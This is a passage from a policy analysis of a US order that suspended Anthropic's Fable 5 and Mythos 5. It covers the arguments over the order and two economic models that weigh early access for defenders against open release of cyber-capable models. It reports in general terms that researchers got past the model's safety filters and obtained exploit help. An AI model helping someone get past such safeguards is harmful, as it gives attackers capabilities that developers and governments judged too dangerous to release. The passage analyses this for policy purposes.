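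With more time, Anthropic could have asked users for passports, but this would have kept out honest foreigners more reliably than spies, because resellers already open thousands of accounts with false identities. The complete withdrawal therefore probably kept hostile states out better than Lutnick's rule would have, but it also cut off every American defender.

### What changed before Commerce lifted the order

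Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter succeeds in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, its testing supports lifting the order more than imposing it.

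Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common severity scale for bypasses, something Commerce did not have on 12 June. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

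Lutnick said in a statement quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not describe the test the model had passed.

### The case for the order

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the administration's action. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a bypass, and that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused when officials asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that senior officials told Politico the controls were a last resort.

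Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, and Amazon's researchers had shown that someone could get past part of those safeguards. If the government had waited weeks for a full evaluation, the model would have stayed available to anyone who discovered the same technique. The government could have reversed a mistaken suspension, but it could not have taken back any exploits made during the wait.

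Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only simple flaws. When it tested other models on the same flaws, several weaker ones also found them, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic's findings are accurate, a hostile state gained nothing from this particular result.

These tests don't fully answer the government's concern. Finding an easy flaw through a bypass shows that the filter failed, but not how the model would handle a hard one. Officials needed to know whether the technique also worked on tasks that only a Mythos-class model could complete. Anthropic says it did not, and that thousands of hours of testing before release had found no universal bypass. The government has published nothing that contradicts this.

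The suspension of Mythos 5 is harder to defend. Glasswing partners already had a version with fewer filters, so a bypass of Fable's filters made no difference to them. Amazon's discovery also gave officials no new reason to worry about spies or stolen accounts at those organisations, though they could reasonably have had that worry already.

Some critics suspected the administration of holding a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. This is some evidence that it was worried about more than one company, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

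### The case that it hurt defenders

In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. They argued that Fable offered attackers no unique help, because AI models had been finding bugs and writing working exploits since the previous year (Fortune, 2026).

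In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers can already break into companies when they choose, because in his experience hired testers nearly always do. He saw no surge of breaches from AI, which he would have expected if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back. He says defenders have far more work than people to do it, and will learn to turn models into dependable labour only if engineers, students and hobbyists can all experiment with the best ones. He compares the ban to earlier fears about encryption and free attack tools such as Metasploit, which he thinks proved more useful to defenders than to attackers.

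Saxe's evidence on breaches has weakened since then. Exploited vulnerabilities and AI-assisted intrusions both increased later in 2026, although many of the attackers used cheap Chinese models that the order did not affect. His premise that attackers rarely need zero-days also implies that finding and fixing more of them would stop few intrusions. His case is stronger for the routine work of correcting misconfigured systems and installing overdue patches.

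The suspension of Fable 5 probably had little effect on much of defenders' work, because Fable already passed many cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which remained available throughout. Defenders lost more from the suspension of Mythos 5, but Anthropic said the order affected none of its other models, so partners may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview.

### Allied countries

Foreign governments and companies lost access along with everyone else, and the order made no exception for allies. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for advanced chips and model weights that favoured 18 close allies, but the Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect.

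*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the suspension showed another government can withdraw that access within days. Users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss", but does not quantify the effect.

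Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of satellite navigation. The possibility that Washington would deny the GPS signal helped persuade Europe, an ally for decades, to build its own system, Galileo. Building an equivalent to a frontier model is harder in one respect, because the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A country that built one would have to keep spending more to keep up.

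Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection, such as negotiated guarantees of access, regional cooperation, and open-weight models that a country runs on its own computers. The last option would mostly mean using Chinese models, which trail the American ones by some months, and Beijing could stop the release of new ones. They also acknowledge that the danger lies mainly in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. A ministry that had neglected its software updates was in much more danger from unpatched flaws than from losing Mythos 5 for a few weeks.

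### Whether anyone can measure the effect

No published study measures how much the suspension hindered defence or identifies an attack that it prevented. Anthropic had found no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos by August, but this is weak evidence that the order was unnecessary, because Fable had been public for only three days when the order arrived.

An 18-day suspension is also too short for its effect to show up in the available counts. In an average 18 days between late May and early November, maintainers patched about 58 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. A 10% drop during the suspension would have meant about six fewer patches, but chance alone could move the total by about 15 in either direction, even if each patch were independent of the others. Many patches also appear weeks after the flaw is discovered, so some of the drop would have come in July, after the models returned.

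Attacks are even harder to count. Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities for January to August averages about ten every 18 days. If these occurred independently at a steady rate, the count for 18 days would usually fall between five and 17, so nobody could have told if the order had prevented three. Without the suspension, a state might also have used Fable to find a flaw in June and saved it for the following year. Preventing that would not have changed any count from that summer.

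A better test would compare organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June with similar ones that waited longer. Researchers would need to count the serious flaws each group found and fixed in the following months. The government chose the first group because they ran or defended critical infrastructure, so the comparison would have to allow for their larger security teams.

### US policy after June

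The government lifted the controls but still claimed the power to impose them. The title of a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), reflects this. Kessler confirmed in his July testimony that his bureau did not think it had needed anyone else's review.

On 26 June OpenAI also limited access to a model at the administration's request, restricting the preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Fortune (2026) reports that the government had approved the partners, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. The company called the restriction a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process for future releases under the executive order of 2 June.

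Two days before the suspension, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and he accepted that government should be able to block a dangerous release. He and the administration therefore agreed that government should have this power, but not on the evidence and procedure needed to use it. The Mayer Brown lawyers suggested that Commerce could publish the technical thresholds that concern it so that every developer would know them in advance.

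In August a group of senators wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick and the national cyber director, about access to advanced models. They wanted to keep America's lead in AI while protecting the country from serious security risks, according to the text published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026).

By December the government also regularly helped decide who received the most permissive access, through joint reviews of applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

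## Models that weigh wider access against hostile use

Two papers from 2026 try to weigh the benefits and harms of wider access in a single calculation, and they reach different conclusions. Both build on an older question in software security about how long someone who finds a flaw should wait before publishing it.

### The best deadline for publishing a flaw

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a planner who sets a deadline for disclosing a vulnerability and a software company that then decides when to release its patch. They found that the company typically takes longer than is best for society, and that the planner can speed it up by shortening the deadline.

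Suppose, with invented figures, that a hidden flaw does one unit of harm a day, because a few attackers find it by themselves, and that a published flaw with no patch does ten. The company needs 40 days to write a patch if it hurries and would take 150 if nobody pressed it. Immediate publication leads to 400 units of harm (40 days at ten a day), waiting for the company leads to 150, and a 40-day deadline leads to 40. The best deadline gives the company just enough time to write the patch if it hurries.

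Arora and colleagues also found that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. If some customers can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by disconnecting a server, the planner can set a shorter deadline. This can raise total harm, because customers without a workaround remain exposed.

T. J. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) added a hacker who chooses whether to search for zero-days and customers who decide whether to install updates. In its model, disclosure can be the best policy only when zero-days are easy for the hacker to find. If they are hard to find, publishing a flaw tells the hacker about one he would not have searched for himself. Cyber-capable models make the search easier, which strengthens the case for disclosure but also means that keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects fewer people.

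### What attackers would learn anyway

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Much of their answer depends on whether each side would get the knowledge anyway and whether it could use it.

The attackers who gain most from published research are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". For a cyber-capable model, a weaker state or its contractors would probably fall within the zone, while a leading intelligence service may already be above it. The zone also includes less skilled attackers than it does for a research paper, because an AI agent can carry out much of the attack for an operator who doesn't understand it.

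The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe thought publishing software flaws often favours defence because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. They warned AI researchers against assuming the same of their own work. No patch can protect society against a better method of finding flaws, because each patch fixes only one known flaw. The backlog of unrepaired flaws from Anthropic's scans suggests that the argument is weaker even for software flaws when there are thousands to fix.

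Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left this argument out of the decision. They would have researchers ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is reasonable for companies that can influence one another, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is harder to apply to a Chinese developer that will publish its weights whatever an American company does.

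### A race over one or two flaws

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of an AI model as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first. It can release the model to both sides at once, give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both for the whole 48-week game. The attacker uses the previous-generation model until the laboratory releases the new one to everyone.

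The defender and the attacker then race over up to three flaws, and each takes one action a week. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Customers install the patch at a steady rate and finish after nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues based this rate on the security company Edgescan's figure of 63 days for the mean repair time in the software sector.

The attacker needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit. It can then attack every week, though each attack does less damage as more customers install the patch. Once the patch has shipped, the attacker can also use it to work out how to write an exploit.

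Every action except shipping can fail. With Mythos Preview, for example, each side has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw in any week it tries. To work out the best strategy for both sides, the researchers start with the last week, when neither side has later weeks to plan for, and work backwards one week at a time. They repeat this for each possible head start. The laboratory then picks the head start that minimizes the harm to the defender plus a penalty for each week it keeps the model from the public.

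The average wait for each step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance of success. Adding these waits, plus a week for shipping, gives the times in the table for a single flaw. These times leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch.

| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
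| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, they both get faster, but the attacker gains more because customers still need nine weeks to install the patch, whichever model wrote it. In the full game, the frequency of attacks rises by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. One unit of welfare is the damage from a week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw.

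A head start restores the defender's advantage. If the attacker stays one generation behind, the defender's welfare improves by 3.75 units, to −9.47, and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. With two flaws, the laboratory's best choice for Mythos Preview is a head start of 24 weeks, which achieves 3.48 of those 3.75 units. Each week of withholding carries a penalty of 0.05 for the laboratory, so extending the head start to the full 48 weeks would add 1.2 units to the penalty but improve the defender's welfare by less than 0.3.

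Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' models rather than on how good the models are. They attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's extra steps, but the table shows that this is only part of the reason, since a defender with the same extra steps still ships first on average with GPT-4o. With Mythos Preview, the attacker is ahead partly because the study assumes that the newest model improved much more at writing exploits than at writing patches.

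### Where the 24 weeks come from

The weekly chances of success are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and gave them published benchmark results and the models' system cards. The simulated experts then estimated how often each AI model would succeed at each step in a week. Benchmarks record whether a model solves a task within a token or time limit, so the experts had to guess how those results translate into a week's work against real software.

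To test how much these guesses matter, the researchers drew 150 random sets of estimates for each of four successive model releases and solved the one-flaw game again. A head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview. The spread of the draws came from how much the five personas disagreed. Since all five were the same language model, they probably share many errors, so the true uncertainty is likely wider.

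Some of the estimates look slow. The panel gave an attacker with Mythos Preview a 29% chance each week of turning a patch into an exploit, an average wait of more than three weeks, but one group was exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure. The 29% estimate has little effect on the result, however. When the researchers varied each rate in turn, this one mattered least, and the speed of writing and testing patches mattered most.

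The best length for a head start is much less certain than the case for having one. In the game, it is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two, because the defender can take only one action a week and needs longer to deal with both. Mythos Preview produced thousands of serious findings within weeks, and the game, which has at most three flaws, does not show how long a head start would be best for that many.

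The best length for the head start also depends on how much harm comes from delaying public release. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this, so they chose a value from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the whole game. At that value, a week's delay does one-twentieth as much harm as a week's attack on an unpatched flaw. A head start for Mythos Preview remained worthwhile at every value they examined, but it became shorter as the harm from delay rose.

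Two other simplifications have opposite effects. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can do. The attacker loses nothing by attacking, so it attacks more than a real one would.

The most important assumption is that the attacker cannot download an equivalent model, steal the weights or use somebody else's account, so the laboratory alone decides when the attacker catches up. Leading open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's tests, or about 17 to 30 weeks. If an attacker could download an equivalent after 17 weeks, the last seven weeks of a 24-week head start would keep the model from the public without holding the attacker back.

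### Who gets a substitute first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that under restricted access, both attackers and defenders look for substitutes, and some find them sooner than others. Landolt and colleagues leave this assumption out. If a state agency finds a substitute in months and a small hospital takes years, the restriction mainly delays the hospital.

His model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can seek substitutes for an AI model. Opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, and become a threat only when the AI model is easy to obtain. The defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that the developer has not chosen for early access.

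Sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λS a year and defenders at a rate of λD. If λS is 2, attackers wait half a year on average. Commey assumes that the chance of success stays constant however long the search has lasted. This simplifies the mathematics but excludes shared events, such as the release of a Chinese model that gives everybody a substitute on the same day.

To compare the two groups, he adds up the time that each can expect to spend with a substitute, discounting later years at a rate of ρ a year. The total for a group with rate λ is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). This total increases with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers more access time than defenders exactly when λS exceeds λD. In his main example, attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. With ρ at 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, a fairly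 small difference.

There are good reasons to think λS is often the larger rate. Unlike a law-abiding hospital, an intelligence service can use a stolen account or stolen weights. A hospital can also lack the hardware to run a model that is free to download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, according to Commey. But nobody has measured either rate, and a large bank may well get a substitute sooner than a poorly funded contractor.

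A higher λS does not by itself justify wide release. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5. After a year, 86% of attackers and 39% of defenders would have a substitute without release, so release gives a new capability to 14% of attackers and 61% of defenders. But if each attacker gains five times as much from the model as each defender, release adds slightly more capability to the attackers (0.68 units against 0.61). Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full benefit, because few would have found a substitute.

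### The threshold for broad release

Commey uses a simplified version of his model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, to derive the point at which open-weight release becomes better than controlled access.

Let M be the total discounted harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day, as they would after an open release. Under controlled access they have to find a substitute first, which reduces the expected harm to M × λS/(λS + ρ). The reduction is smaller when they find a substitute faster.

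Let L be the net loss from open release if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute. It is the harm done by sophisticated and opportunistic attackers, plus the loss from being unable to recall the weights, minus the gains to defenders and other users. In the real world, sophisticated attackers would do some of their harm under controlled access too, so that harm should not count against open release. Open release is therefore better when M × λS/(λS + ρ) is greater than L. The two policies are equally good at a substitution rate of ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = L/M. Controlled access is better below that rate, and open release is better above it.

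For example, if M is 10, L is 6 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so release is better if attackers would need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If L is 9 instead, the threshold rises to 3.15 a year, and release is better only if they would need less than about 3.8 months on average.

No threshold exists if L is at least as large as M, because opportunistic misuse and the permanence of the release then do so much damage that controlled access is better even if every state already has an equivalent model. There is also no threshold if L is zero or negative, because the benefits of release then outweigh its harms even if restriction could keep sophisticated attackers out permanently. Evidence about how fast China can catch up therefore settles the dispute only if L is greater than zero and less than M.

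The discount rate affects the result more than it may seem. If attackers need 5.5 months on average, the middle of AISI's range, restriction prevents only 14% of their discounted harm at ρ = 0.35, because the calculation counts their use of the model for all future years. But AI models go out of date quickly, and many of the flaws they can find will eventually be fixed. If only the first year mattered, the same delay would prevent about 41% of the attackers' use. Supporters and opponents of restriction could therefore agree on how long it delays attackers but disagree about whether the delay is worth much.

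### Which policy wins

Commey then uses a fuller model to compare four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, immediate open weights with default safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. In this model, a large capability gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. He assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. The safeguards may still be worthwhile if they deter enough opportunistic attackers to make up for the defensive work they obstruct.

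In his main example, a defender-first period of 1.72 years does best, slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. He warns against treating this length as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

Few of the inputs are known, so he also tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, spread evenly across ranges he chose. He then repeated this with wider ranges. The defender-first share for the wider ranges is what remains after subtracting the other three shares from the total.

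| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first period, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Each share is the fraction of the combinations Commey tried in which a policy came first, such as 43.6% for open weights with safeguards. The shares are not probabilities, because the world may resemble some combinations much more than others. With narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time, so its share varied more than fourfold with the choice of ranges alone. In 118 of the 642 combinations where the defender-first period won, its lead was negligible.

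The changes in these shares are more informative than their levels. Controlled access came out best 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2% of the time when it was in the highest quarter. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers made less difference, reducing controlled access's share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Open weights with safeguards gained most when extra defenders were highly productive, with their share rising from 26.8% to 60.4%.

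In this model, the strongest reason to keep weights closed is the number of criminals and amateurs who could not otherwise get the capability. They affect the ranking more than hostile states do, so a debate about hostile states alone omits the larger effect.

### The chance that a head start succeeds

A period of exclusive access protects people only if defenders put repairs in place before attackers find a substitute and before the period ends. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. If defenders deploy a repair at a rate of μ a year and the period lasts τ years, the chance is

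μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers, and the second is the chance that either finishes before the period ends.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It sets τ at half a year and the attackers' average wait at 5.5 months, so λS is about 2.18 per year. The wait is based on the lag of open-weight models, which is only a rough guide, since a state could steal an account much sooner or take longer to put a downloaded model to use. The three repair rates come from figures cited in the dispute.

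| Repair figure | μ per year | Chance that a repair comes in time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean repair time of 63 days | 5.8 | 71% |
| 12% of reported flaws patched, assuming reports were four months old on average | 0.40 | 11% |
| 1% of all findings patched in five months | 0.024 | 0.7% |

The head start looks either fairly good or almost worthless, depending on the figure used, because the figures measure different parts of the process. The 63-day mean is the average time organisations take to deal with known flaws in systems they run, usually after a patch exists. It normally covers only the repairs they complete. Landolt and colleagues use it for the last stage of their race, when customers install the patch.

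The 1% figure, from Garrity's September analysis of Anthropic's scans, measures from a much earlier stage. It is the share of all findings, checked or not, for which maintainers have published a patch, and it counts the patch before any customer has installed it. The 12% figure excludes findings that Anthropic had not reported but still includes those that maintainers will reasonably ignore.

None of the three therefore gives the rate that the formula needs, which would be based on the time from when defenders get the model to when a repair protects the machines at risk. The 63 days leave out the stages before the patch, so 71% is probably too high for open-source software, though it could be too low for a company that scans and updates its own software, as Mozilla does.

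The formula also covers only a single repair. If defenders have to fix ten flaws, each at the 63-day rate, they have only about a 26% chance of fixing all ten in time, and an attacker with a substitute may need just one that is still unfixed.

Extending the period of exclusive access helps much less than speeding up repairs. At the 63-day rate, three months give a 63% chance of success and six months give 71%, while an unlimited period would give only 73%. At the slowest rate, even an unlimited period would give about 1%, because attackers would nearly always find a substitute first. Commey therefore recommends tying a defender-first release to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. In July 2026 the White House set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to check AI-assisted findings and pass them to the defenders of government systems and critical infrastructure.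 Its announcement gave no repair times, so it is too early to tell how much the clearing house raises μ.

### Why the verdicts differ

Landolt and colleagues recommend a head start for defenders in almost every case, while Commey finds that each of the four policies is best under some conditions. Much of the disagreement comes from who counts as a defender. The race that Landolt and colleagues describe has only one defender, and the laboratory gives it the AI model, so early access for defenders excludes nobody who has software to protect. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. The hospital with the booking program was not among them, and in Commey's model its delay counts as a harm of restriction.

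The two papers also compare the head start with different alternatives. In the race, the only benefits of public release are better patches and an end to the laboratory's losses from delay. Commey adds gains in privacy, competition and local control, which he assumes are larger for open weights. Controlled access came out best 31.5% of the time when these gains were in the lowest quarter of their range, and 6.5% of the time when they were in the highest. Someone who thinks the choice should depend only on security would give these gains less weight and favour restriction in more cases.

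One of Commey's assumptions, by contrast, favours wider access. He assumes that defenders who start using a model do not help attackers, but a published patch can show an attacker where the flaw was. In the race model, which includes this effect, attackers facing two flaws used patches this way up to 54% of the time when customers were slow to install them, and not at all when customers finished within about two weeks. Giving the AI model to many more defenders would therefore do more good and less harm where software updates automatically.

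The two papers' conclusions would be closer under different assumptions. If the attacker in the race could download an equivalent model, a head start would lose its value from then on. If sophisticated attackers in Commey's model almost never found substitutes, restricting an AI model would prevent nearly all the harm they could do with it, which would strengthen the case for a defender-first period or controlled access. In both papers, the value of a head start also depends heavily on the speed of repair.

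The models also differ in whose interests determine the decision. In the race model, the laboratory weighs the defender's welfare against its own losses from delay, so it may choose a shorter head start than society would want. Commey ranks policies by their effect on society and warns that a company's interests can distort the decision. A company that earns money from restricted access may restrict too much, while one that wants its model to become the industry standard may release too soon, because other people will be the ones harmed by misuse.

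### What both papers omit

Neither paper separately models public access through a developer's service with filters on dangerous requests. In the race model, a public release gives the attacker everything the defender has, and Landolt and colleagues leave guardrails to future work. Commey treats hosted access as a form of control, and the broad releases he considers all involve publishing the weights. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic chose filtered public access for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

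In Commey's terms, a filtered public service would reach more defenders than controlled access and avoid most of the permanent harm of open weights. It would also let in more opportunistic attackers than vetting does, though perhaps fewer than open weights, whose safeguards anyone can remove. It might do better than several of his four policies, but nobody has run the comparison. The result would depend heavily on how often the filters fail and how much legitimate work they block.

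Both papers also leave out the faults that users find in the AI model itself. In both, releasing an AI model can lead to repairs in other software, but it never makes that model or its successor safer. Including this benefit would favour wide hosted access, though it might add little for the most serious faults, many of which were found without a public release.

Access decisions can also change how quickly substitutes arrive, but Commey treats that rate, λS, as fixed. If restricting access slows distillation, it delays attackers by more than a fixed rate implies. Including competitors' releases in λS creates a similar problem, because each American company could then cite the others' models as a reason to release its own, an argument Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to exclude.

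Defenders can also benefit from a model they never use. For example, Anthropic's scanning service sends its findings to maintainers. In both papers, defenders are better protected only when they have a capable model themselves. A policy of limiting access but sharing results widely would need its own entry in the comparison, with a repair rate that depends mainly on how quickly maintainers can handle the findings.

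Finally, each paper covers the release of one model, but developers now replace their models every few months. If every new model came with a 24-week head start, defenders outside the programme might spend most of their time at least one generation behind the selected ones. Attackers would also be behind unless they had a substitute model or had stolen the weights. An analysis of a single release cannot show whether the excluded defenders would lose more from this repeated delay than they gained from the selected defenders' repairs.
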